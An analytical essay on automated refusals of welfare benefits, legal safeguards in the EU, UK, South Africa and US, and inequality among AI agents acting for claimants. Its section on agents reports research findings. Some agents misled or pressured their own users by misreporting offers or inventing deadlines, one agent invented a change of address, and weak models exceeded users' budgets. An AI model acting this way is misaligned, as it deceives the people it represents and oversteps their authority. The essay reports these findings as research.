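Reviewers will miss some wrongful refusals, leaving the people affected to get them corrected. The cleaner who was refused a rent supplement because of 2,000 in back pay must find out that software made the decision, learn why, reach someone who can change it, prove the mistake and collect the money. Some people drop out at each of these five steps. If 80% of those who reach each step complete it, 33% of wrongly refused people get their money. If 60% do, only 8% get it. A moderate disadvantage at each step therefore makes people about a quarter as likely to be paid.

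The cleaner's legal rights along the way depend on the country and on whether an official took part in the decision.

### When a decision counts as solely automated

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from making decisions solely by automated processing if those decisions have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a rent supplement does both. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or a law authorises it.

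A benefits office can't easily rely on consent, because someone who needs the money for rent isn't free to say no. It therefore needs a law that permits automated decisions and contains safeguards for the people affected. German administrative law, for instance, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion. Under that rule, an office could automate an earnings calculation but not a judgement about whether payslips look suspicious.

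In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much harder for an office to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from another organisation and leaving the decision to its own staff. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, but the agency gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency would not count as having made a decision.

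The Court did not specify how closely a lender must follow the score. If a benefits office suspends 98 of every 100 claims with a fraud score above 0.70, the score effectively determines the outcome. If staff investigate every such claim and suspend 40 of every 100, it probably doesn't. An office between these two cases can't be sure whether the score determines the outcome, and would be safer giving claimants the same rights whether it does or not.

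In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. According to PPC Land, a news site about digital marketing, the new version would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, and they could do so even where a human could decide instead. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the current general ban on such decisions.

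National governments seem less willing to change the article. The digital rights network EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council, where the governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the changes to the article's structure. The Council agreed its final position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament should have a position in February, after which the two institutions will negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The present Article 22 applies until they agree, so an office shouldn't design a system around the proposed one.

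### Learning that a system decided

The cleaner's refusal letter ends with an official's printed name and doesn't mention software. Under the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions must tell people that it does and give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. It can usually do this in a privacy notice, which the cleaner may have dismissed months earlier without reading.

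In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five people were unaware of their right to have a person step in when software decides something about them. An office can inform more people by explaining this right at the top of the refusal letter, in the claimant's own language, with a telephone number that a person answers.

The EU's AI Act will add further duties for high-risk systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. The authority will have to tell claimants that it uses such a system, even if the system only assists an official. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Before using the system, it must assess the risks to fundamental rights. The assessment must cover which groups the system could harm, how people will oversee it and how those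 affected can complain.

EU legislators have postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Council gave the amendment its final approval in June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. Until the duties begin, claimants must rely mainly on data protection law and their country's ordinary rules on public decisions.

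The AI Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. If a fixed formula refuses the cleaner's claim, Article 22 applies but the AI Act probably does not, although the cleaner loses as much money as if an AI system had refused it.

### Uber's automatic suspensions

The largest case about solely automated decisions concerns drivers for the ride-hailing company Uber, which the Dutch data protection authority fined €824,990,000 in a decision of 17 August 2026. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine would be the second-largest yet under the GDPR.

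CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, reports the finding that Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts without any human involvement between 2018 and 2022. The deactivations that counted as automated decisions were temporary ones for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Drivers came under suspicion of fraud if, for example, the software concluded that they had taken detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they didn't intend to complete. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

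The Dutch authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

Uber disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could contest them. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber has appealed, and no court has made a final decision.

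The figure of 126 is a poor measure of how many drivers the system harmed, because it covers only one of the years in question and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority hasn't published a total, so outsiders can't judge whether the number of drivers harmed was small. The fine depended partly on Uber's size. It equals about 1.85% of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%.

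The appeal may settle whether a person decided on permanent removals, but the temporary suspensions matter more for a benefits office. Even if a driver could dispute a suspension afterwards, the software had already stopped their income. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said a human should have looked at the decisions first. The same reasoning applies to an office that suspends the cleaner's supplement at once and offers a review in six weeks.

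The case also shows how slowly a regulator can act. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained on behalf of 171 drivers in 2020. The French authority passed the case to the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, and the decision on automation came six years later. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data outside the EU. None of this money goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

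### Reasons that a claimant can check

Suppose the cleaner now knows that software refused the claim and asks why. The reply "Your average earnings exceed the limit" describes the calculation accurately but gives the cleaner nothing to check. A useful letter would list the three amounts, the total of 15,600 and the limit of 15,000 for three months. It would also state that the claim would have succeeded if more than 600 of that income had fallen outside the period. The cleaner could then see that the last payslip includes 2,000 from the year before.

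EU law now requires something close to this for solely automated decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a phone company refused someone a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. It held that the person was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result may be. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

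When a system changes its own procedure, "actually applied" means that the office must explain the version that was running when it refused the claim.

An explanation helps less when the system used a risk score. The office might tell the cleaner that a score of 0.74 would have been 0.58 if all three payslips had been equal. But the payslips were unequal, so the cleaner has no false fact to correct and can only argue that uneven pay isn't a sign of fraud, which is hard to prove from one person's file. The office should therefore have to name a specific suspected breach, such as an undeclared second job, before it stops a payment, so that the cleaner can answer the accusation with evidence.

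### When an official signs the recommendation

The United Kingdom has replaced the older European rule with its own. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. The person affected has a right to be informed about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result (Huq, 2026, *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*).

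These safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Suppose the software recommends refusing the cleaner's claim, and an official reads the recommendation for 42 seconds and signs it. If that counts as meaningful involvement, the cleaner has fewer specific rights than someone refused by the software alone. The cleaner can still appeal through the ordinary benefits process, but may never learn that the official relied on software. The SCHUFA ruling is of limited help because it came after the UK left the EU and doesn't bind British courts.

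The rule gives an office a reason to add a nominal reviewer, as Green feared. Much depends on how "meaningful" is defined. In 2025, the Dutch authority proposed a demanding test in draft guidance, which would require the reviewer to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when necessary. An office could use the results of planted-error checks to show that its reviewers meet such a test, but a signature alone is very weak evidence.

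Huq argues that an older rule of British public law can fill part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, an education minister ordered a newly elected council to carry out an earlier plan to abolish its grammar schools. Because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, the minister doubted that the council could select pupils in time, but had not checked whether it could do so without them. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

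On Huq's reading, an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must ask about the claimant and also whether the system is suitable for the decision and how reliable it is. An official who accepts a fraud score without knowing how often it wrongly flags irregular workers may therefore be acting unlawfully.

The argument is persuasive, but it would help few claimants directly. Courts mostly let the authority choose its inquiries, and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, questions whether that standard is strict enough where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Huq thinks it is, because the more officials rely on the system, the more a rational decision depends on reliable information about it. Under either view, the cleaner would need a lawyer, evidence of what the official knew, and patience for a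 court case that would usually end with the office making the decision again. Publishing the system's error rates for each group would help most claimants more, because a welfare adviser could cite them in an ordinary appeal.

### An appeal that could not hear new evidence

In South Africa, automated checks have decided claims for the Social Relief of Distress grant, and appeals have repeated the same checks. The government created the grant in May 2020 for working-age adults who couldn't support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about $23, to some 8 million people. From April 2022 people could apply only online, and software compared their claims with bank accounts and government databases. When the bank check and the databases conflicted, the bank check prevailed.

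The bank check counted money entering an account, whatever it was for. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out that a deposit might be a loan, or money that the applicant received for somebody else. This is the cleaner's problem on a national scale, because the software had the right amount but misclassified it.

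An applicant who appealed could not submit new information. For example, they couldn't send a letter from a neighbour to show that a deposit in their account was a repaid loan. The appeal was based on the same application form, so it was likely to produce the same answer.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged these rules. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled largely in their favour. Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ordered the following changes, among others:

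| Old rule or practice | High Court's ruling |
|---|---|
| People could apply only online | They may also apply at the agency's offices |
| Any money received could count as income | Income means money received regularly from work, business or investments |
| Software checked applicants' means against bank records and databases | The regulations that required these checks are invalid |
| No new evidence on appeal | Applicants may submit new evidence |

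The number of wrongful refusals is uncertain. A research unit's 2021 report, which the applicants cited, suggested that outdated employment data led the government to reject about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. The report predates the online-only rules, so it can't measure their effect. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month, so some of those refused no longer qualified.

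South Africa's National Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable test available for a grant of this size, and argued that appeals reduced wrongful exclusions. But the government's lawyers conceded that the appeal was too narrow and should allow new evidence. Without that change, the Treasury's second argument fails, because applicants can't use an appeal to correct mistakes that only new evidence would show.

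The government then went to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the challengers cited a 33% rate of wrongful exclusion from database errors and a 99% rejection rate on appeal. That rejection rate would be appropriate if 99% of the people appealing had been correctly refused. But if even a tenth had been wrongly refused, a working appeal process would have upheld 10% of appeals instead of 1%.

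The judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones, internet access or digital skills, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The government warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. That estimate covers the whole order, which also calls for a higher grant and income limit, so it doesn't show how much it would cost just to accept letters.

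By 25 November the court had not given judgment. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government has postponed its plan for permanent income support until the court rules. In South Africa an appeal ordinarily suspends a High Court order, so a refused applicant may have gained nothing in the 22 months since the High Court's ruling.

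### Keeping payments going in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. PPC Land mentions a proposed SECURE Data Act that would require disclosure and an opt-out for profiling used in decisions about healthcare, housing or employment, but Congress hasn't passed it. Claimants instead rely on constitutional rights and benefit rules, many of which predate the software.

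In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer people on welfare a hearing before it stops their payments. The state has to give its reasons in advance and let the recipient question the evidence and speak to an impartial decision-maker. The Court required a chance to speak in person because most recipients lacked the education to argue effectively in writing and couldn't obtain professional help. An online-only appeal would disadvantage people who face the same difficulties.

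The Court required less for disability benefits in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), allowing the government to stop them before a hearing. It told judges to weigh how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake and how much another safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government. If an office's tests show that its software wrongly refuses 20% of irregular workers and that a telephone call would catch most of those mistakes, a court has a strong reason to require the call.

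Under the rules for food aid, a state must normally give a household at least ten days' notice before reducing or stopping its benefits. The household has 90 days to request a hearing, and the state must decide within 60 days of the request. If the household requests a hearing within the notice period, payments continue at the old level, but only until its current period of eligibility ends.

That last condition leaves a large gap, because a household whose renewal the state refuses has no right under this rule to continued payment while it appeals. In Indiana, the people who lost food aid at renewal under the automated system were poorer and more often disabled than those who left food aid elsewhere. A household that keeps its payments must repay them if it loses, which may deter people with no savings from appealing even when they are right. To encourage appeals, an office could keep paying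 while a renewal is disputed and recover the money only in cases of fraud.

The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI to offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. It doesn't directly bind the states, which run food aid and Medicaid. State laws on automated decisions often concern private companies. For example, California's privacy regulations will give people rights to notice, information and in many cases an opt-out from January 2027, but only when a business makes the decision. Someone refused a benefit in California requests a state hearing, as they would have before automation.

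### Who uses appeals

Few agencies publish appeal and success rates by income or education, so the evidence on inequality is mostly indirect. Most people don't appeal. KFF, an American health policy organisation, found in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* that customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims on the federal marketplace. Insurers reversed about 44% of the denials that were appealed. People probably appeal the denials that are most obviously wrong, so the error rate across all denials is probably lower, but the figure suggests that many more people could have won if they had appealed.

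The clearest evidence of unequal use of appeals comes from property tax. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that minority homeowners in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, were less likely to appeal their assessments, less likely to win when they did, and received smaller reductions when they won. Each disadvantage reduced their share of the corrections, as in the cleaner's case. Homeowners are better off than most benefit claimants, so the gaps among claimants may differ in size.

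Having help also seems to improve a claimant's chances. The US Government Accountability Office (2017) reported in *Social Security Disability* that judges granted disability benefits nearly three times as often to claimants with a representative as to otherwise similar claimants without one. Representatives usually earn a fee only if the claimant wins, so they prefer strong cases, which probably explains part of the difference. But they also know which medical records the judge needs to see.

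The Uber and South African cases both depended on organisations with lawyers. It is hard to imagine 171 drivers each bringing a case that took six years, or a person living on R370 a month challenging the government's regulations alone. The law can reduce this inequality by letting organisations complain on behalf of many people, as the GDPR does.

Appeals can give an office a misleading picture of its errors. Suppose 60 salaried claimants and 10 irregular workers win their appeals in a month. A manager might conclude that the system makes most of its mistakes on salaried people's claims and spend the repair budget there, when irregular workers simply gave up more often.

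### Reviewing refusals without waiting for an appeal

One answer to unequal appeals is to have an official review every refusal, whether or not the person appeals. In the rent supplement example, the software wrongly refuses 27 salaried people and 30 irregular workers a day. Suppose two-thirds of these salaried people and one-fifth of these irregular workers would win an appeal. If reviewers instead checked every refusal and caught 70% of the mistakes in each group, the results would be as follows.

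| Wrongful refusals left uncorrected each day | Salaried people | Irregular workers |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal or review | 27 | 30 |
| Appeals only | 9 | 24 |
| Automatic review only | 8 | 9 |
| Automatic review, then appeals | 3 | 7 |

Automatic review alone leaves the two groups almost equal, because nobody has to ask for it. Adding appeals helps both groups but widens the gap again, since salaried people use them more successfully. The wider gap doesn't justify abolishing appeals, because without them two more irregular workers and five more salaried people a day would go without money they are legally entitled to. The figures depend on the assumption that people are as likely as anyone else to win an appeal when reviewers have missed a mistake in their case. They may be less likely to win, because the remaining mistakes are harder to prove.

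The main objection to automatic review is that it would occupy 15 reviewers at this office, whereas appeals concentrate staff time on people who believe the office is wrong. The office could save some of that time by automating fewer refusals. It could also review only some refusals, but it should use random checks to help choose them, because appeals mostly come from people who know how to appeal.

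Automatic review can't replace the claimant's own account either. Before confirming a refusal, the reviewer should ask the cleaner a specific question, such as "Why was your pay higher in March?" Someone who would never write an appeal can often answer a question like that by phone.

If the cleaner still disagrees after the review, the appeal should go to someone who took no part in the review, preferably outside the office. Otherwise the first reviewer's mistake counts against the cleaner, who has to persuade an official that both a colleague and the software were wrong. The cleaner should be able to appeal by speaking to someone, add evidence, and see everything the reviewer saw.

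Winning an appeal doesn't guarantee payment. The South African High Court found that 10% to 15% of people whose grants the government had approved went unpaid each month. The government blamed early problems with the system and incorrect bank details, but had no plan to fix them. An office should therefore count an appeal as finished only when the money arrives, including any missed payments. If the cleaner owes late fees because the supplement stopped, the office should repay those too, because the missed payments alone may not be enough to keep the tenancy.

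## Helping people who have weaker AI agents or none

An AI agent could do much of the work that leads people to give up on a claim or an appeal. People who want someone else to do this work now need a lawyer, a welfare adviser or a patient relative. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets*, MIT researcher Peyman Shahidi says that people use human intermediaries because intermediaries cost less than doing the job yourself, know more about it or have far more experience of it. He thinks AI agents suit the same jobs for the same reasons.

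If every claimant had an equally good agent, the people who struggle most with forms would have the most to gain. But agents cost money, vary in quality and need instructions, so the people who already manage well could benefit most instead.

### Availability, quality and quantity

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue that people's access to agents can differ in availability, quality and quantity. Availability covers whether anyone offers an agent where a person lives, and whether that person can afford it, understand it and use it in their own language. Having a chatbot is not enough. If the cleaner's free chatbot can explain the earnings rule but can't log in to the benefits website, the cleaner still has to do the work.

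Quality includes an agent's reasoning, speed, reliability, ability to use other systems and disposition, such as how hard it bargains. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that uneven performance across languages could worsen exclusion. Quantity matters because several agents can work at once. Someone looking for a flat could have a separate agent watching each letting site and applying within seconds of a new listing. Adding more agents helps less if they all work alike.

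Sharp and colleagues think these gaps differ from earlier ones, such as unequal access to computers, because an agent is a delegate rather than a tool. A tenant with a better word processor still has to write each letter, while one with agents can set a goal and have them pursue fifty landlords at once. Agents also deal directly with other people's agents, so a person's result can depend on whose agent is better.

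People with few other sources of help will probably depend most on their agents. If an agent fails on the day a renewal is due, a claimant with an accountant can call them, but a cleaner without one may miss the deadline. Sharp and colleagues therefore treat dependence as making the other differences matter more.

Their paper is mainly an argument about what could happen. Some of the best measurements of a better agent's value come from a week of trading second-hand goods in an office.

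### Project Deal

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic set up a market in which its Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 volunteers each had $100 to spend. A model first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

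Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, and nobody knew which they had. Afterwards, the volunteers carried out the 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, that agents had made in one of the all-Opus markets.

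| | Effect of having the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Average fairness rating (4 is the midpoint of a 7-point scale) | 4.05, compared with 4.06 for the weaker model |

The price differences were about a fifth of the median price ($12) and an eighth of the mean ($20.05). One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

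The volunteers mostly didn't notice the difference. They saw the results of all four markets before they learned which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. But 28 people are too few to show that nobody can tell the difference. The fairness ratings are hard to interpret because the scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and deals that were unfair in opposite directions would average near 4.

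Random assignment makes this good evidence that the model affected the results, although the price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals. The estimates use only completed deals and, as Anthropic acknowledges, may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The additional deals may also have depended on other people having a weaker model. The all-Opus market that counted had 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three, so there is no sign that giving everyone the stronger model would have increased trade.

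The volunteers worked for an AI company and were trading with colleagues, and their worst outcome was a bad price for something they could spare. The experiment therefore can't show how large the gap would be for people who have never instructed an AI system, for essential purchases, or against a company that designed its agent to exploit weaker ones.

### The model or the instructions

Anthropic found little sign that people's instructions mattered. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices, and buyers who asked for it paid no less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models because the volunteers chose their own instructions, and it covers only bargaining style. In a large competition between agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) found that negotiations were more likely to end in a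 deal when agents expressed gratitude, were positive and asked questions, and less likely to when conversations were long.

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested instructions more directly. Each participant wrote one strategy for an agent buying a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent selling it. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents won more of it, and they could rehearse as often as they liked.

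Results varied at least as much between these agents as between people who bargained for themselves. The text of the instructions accounted for about 63% of the variation. Characteristics of the people who wrote them, including gender and personality, accounted for about 17%, although the agents had no information about these people. Better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and think it could become a new source of inequality.

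In an earlier experiment, *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave nine models the same basic instructions and had them bargain over real cars, homes and electronic devices. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Weak models selling to DeepSeek-R1, a strong one, got on average 9.5% less than DeepSeek-R1 got when it sold to a copy of itself. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more.

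Some weak models also exceeded their users' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, compared with less than 3% for newer models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price, so it would affect the people least able to cover the difference. The models tested are now old, and current cheap ones may make fewer such mistakes.

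Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, varied both models and instructions in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best. But capability had much less influence on how the two sides split the gains. How patient the agents were instructed to be accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment produced. Alibaba's top Qwen model was also the weakest seller against other companies' top models, so a more capable model doesn't reliably get better terms.

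The most likely explanation is that weak models make outright blunders, and that once a model is competent, instructions often matter more than additional ability. Project Deal doesn't fully fit this explanation, because Haiku 4.5 could trade competently and still got worse prices. However, its volunteers had only a short interview to instruct their agents, while participants in the car experiment could revise a detailed strategy. A better model may matter more when the instructions are brief, though no study has tested this.

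Someone with little money and little experience of computers may have a weaker model and also give it weaker instructions. A free upgrade would fix only the model, but interviewing the user well might improve the instructions. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations in which some agents could consult their user, played by another AI model, and others had only a written description of what the user wanted. Agents that could consult the user throughout won 13.7% more than those with only the description, and agents that talked to the user only at the start won 7.0% more. Consulting a user who left everything to the agent made no difference.

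Consultation also brought a new problem. In 14.3% of games, agents misled or pressured their own users, for example by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline. A claimant who can't read the correspondence with the office would be unlikely to notice.

### Using an agent to claim a benefit

These results don't carry over directly to a benefits office. The law sets the amount of the cleaner's rent supplement, so a more persuasive agent shouldn't win a larger one. But a better agent could still find the provision on back pay, send the right payslip and meet the deadline. It could also bargain over matters left to officials' discretion, such as how quickly a claimant must repay an overpayment.

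Other people's agents can even help someone who isn't using one. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with different kinds of AI help. When participants let an agent trade for them, counterparts acting without help gained 21.6% more, because the agents proposed trades that benefited both sides. A claim for a rent supplement also takes nothing from other claimants, as long as the office has enough staff to process every claim.

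When an office is short of staff, AI agents can hurt people who don't have one. Suppose an office can decide 500 appeals a month and receives 300 from salaried people and 200 from irregular workers. Agents then make appealing so easy that salaried people file 900 a month and irregular workers 300. After three months, 2,100 appeals are waiting, more than four months' work. Many of the new appeals may be justified, and the office should want to hear them. But if it handles appeals in order of arrival, an irregular worker who finally manages to write one without help joins the end of a much longer queue. The office could instead start with appeals from people whose payments have stopped.

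Sharp and colleagues describe two directions public services could take. Agents that fill in forms and look for unclaimed benefits could reduce administrative burdens, which weigh most on poorer people. Or governments could redesign services around agents and leave people without one worse off than before. The second outcome is plausible, because Indiana's welfare offices lost many poor claimants after replacing caseworkers' help with a website and call centres.

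An invented example shows how the same technology could do either. As before, 1,000 salaried people and 1,000 irregular workers are entitled to the supplement, and 900 of the salaried people and 600 of the irregular workers obtain a decision. Suppose an agent helps half of the people who would otherwise fail. Among people with an agent, the success rate then rises from 90% to 95% for salaried people and from 60% to 80% for irregular workers. At first, 80% of salaried people and 20% of irregular workers have an agent.

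| People who obtain a decision | Salaried people | Irregular workers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an agent | 900 | 600 | 300 |
| Private agents only | 940 | 640 | 300 |
| Private agents only, and success without an agent falls by a third after a redesign | 880 | 480 | 400 |
| No redesign, and half of the people without an agent use a free public one | 945 | 720 | 225 |
| The same, and staff help everyone else just as well | 950 | 800 | 150 |

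With private agents alone, each group gains 40 decisions, because an agent helps an irregular worker four times as much but irregular workers are a quarter as likely to have one. After the redesign, both groups do worse than before agents existed, even though the new service may work perfectly for everyone who has an agent. The example overstates the benefit of agents, because the people who adopt them first are often those who would have managed without them.

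People without an AI agent may still be able to bargain well. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) found that 216 people bargaining with each other gained about as much in total as leading AI models did with each other. This doesn't show how a person would do against an agent, but it suggests that many people without one mainly lack the time to search, write and wait.

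### Who answers for an agent's mistake

An agent can also get the person it represents into trouble by making things up. In Project Deal, one agent explained a slow reply by inventing a move to a new home. This was harmless in a conversation about borrowing a dog for a day, but an invented change of address on a benefit claim could lead to a fraud investigation. People with weak agents would probably be wrongly flagged more often, and could find it harder to prove that the software had made up the detail.

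Before an agent submits a claim, it should read the important facts back to the claimant in plain language, such as "You earned 7,100 in March, including 2,000 for work you did last year". The office should not treat an agent's false statement as evidence of dishonesty unless the claimant knew it was false. A public body or company that supplies an agent should compensate the claimant for losses the agent's mistakes cause. Without these protections, claimants would take the blame for mistakes made by software they don't understand.

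### Agents and the power of platforms

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could shift power from online platforms to their users. Platforms now decide what people see and make it hard for them to leave. An agent that worked for its user could compare services, challenge unfair charges and use several platforms at once. This would give ordinary people help that mostly wealthy people can afford now.

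Many platforms block users' AI agents, often without telling the users, and Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Agents would have to identify themselves, and platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents. Platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and only by the least restrictive means. In June 2026, US Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of a related bill, the AI AGENT Act.

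Pattison and colleagues accept that people with weaker agents may lose out, but consider it an open question whether this would be worse than existing inequalities. Their argument is strongest for shopping, where a dissatisfied user can go elsewhere, but the cleaner can't take a rent supplement claim to a rival office. Agents could help claimants by finding grievances they share. If 300 people's agents compared refusals and found that back pay appeared in all of them, the claimants could complain together without any of them having to understand the formula.

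A benefits office should let claimants use their own agents instead of requiring everyone to use the official assistant. It may need to limit automated traffic to keep its website working, but if it blocks a claimant's agent, it should warn the claimant and extend the deadline. Without a warning, the claimant may not learn that the form never arrived until the rent is due.

### A public agent

A government could give everyone a free agent or pay for people to use private ones. Sharp and colleagues discuss a proposal for "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people could buy better ones. They leave open whether governments should provide or subsidise these agents, and warn that relying on one supplier could weaken competition and make it hard to switch to another.

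For people claiming benefits, whom an agent works for may matter more than its price. A government assistant, such as the UAE's Mira, may repeat mistakes in the government's records, whereas an agent working for the claimant should question those records and offer to draft an appeal. Claimants also need to be able to ask whether a cash payment counts as income without worrying that the question will reach an investigator.

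A legal aid service or an ombudsman could run the public agent, with a separate budget and conversations that the office can't read. This would cost more than adding an assistant to the office's website. The government could limit the cost by restricting the agent to public services, where the forms and rules are known, instead of matching everything a private agent can do.

People may also avoid using the kind of agent that would help them most. Zhu, Thain and colleagues found that 44% of their participants most liked an agent that gave advice and only 19% most liked one that acted for them, although only the agent that acted significantly increased groups' gains. A public agent should therefore offer both, so that a claimant who doesn't trust it to send a form can still use it to check the form. It should begin with an interview, by voice if the claimant prefers, because the people who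 most need help are unlikely to write good instructions.

### A minimum standard

A minimum standard of quality for agents works well where everyone who qualifies gets the benefit. If the cleaner's agent can obtain the correct decision, it doesn't matter that someone else's writes more elegantly. The standard is not enough for public housing, because a better agent can still get its user ahead in the queue. The office should reduce that advantage. If homes go to whoever applies first, for example, it could instead collect applications for a month and draw lots among equally eligible people.

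The standard should measure results, not the model's name or size. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on standard tasks. An office could create test claims with known answers, including some with back pay, cash wages or missing documents, and submit them through the public agent, popular private ones and a member of staff. If one agent gets the right decision 95% of the time and another 85%, about 140 claims for each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The office needs separate results for each language, since an agent that passes in Arabic or English may fail in Malayalam.

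Testing matters because complaints may not reveal the problem. A claimant who is refused doesn't see that a better agent would have obtained approval. The Project Deal volunteers barely noticed their disadvantage even when they could compare several sets of results.

### Disclosure and matching

People can't see the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, and telling them which model represents them may not help much. "Haiku 4.5" means little to most claimants, and those who understood it might be unable to afford anything better. A more useful notice would state how often the agent gets the right result on claims like theirs, who pays for the agent and where to find free help.

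Disclosing the strength of a person's agent to the other side is risky, because a company's agent could use this information to demand a higher price from someone with a weak model. Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and their authority to act. A benefits office needs those details to protect claimants' data, but it doesn't need to know whether a claimant has the free or the premium version of an agent. If the office records the version for research, it should hide it from the system and the officials who decide the claim.

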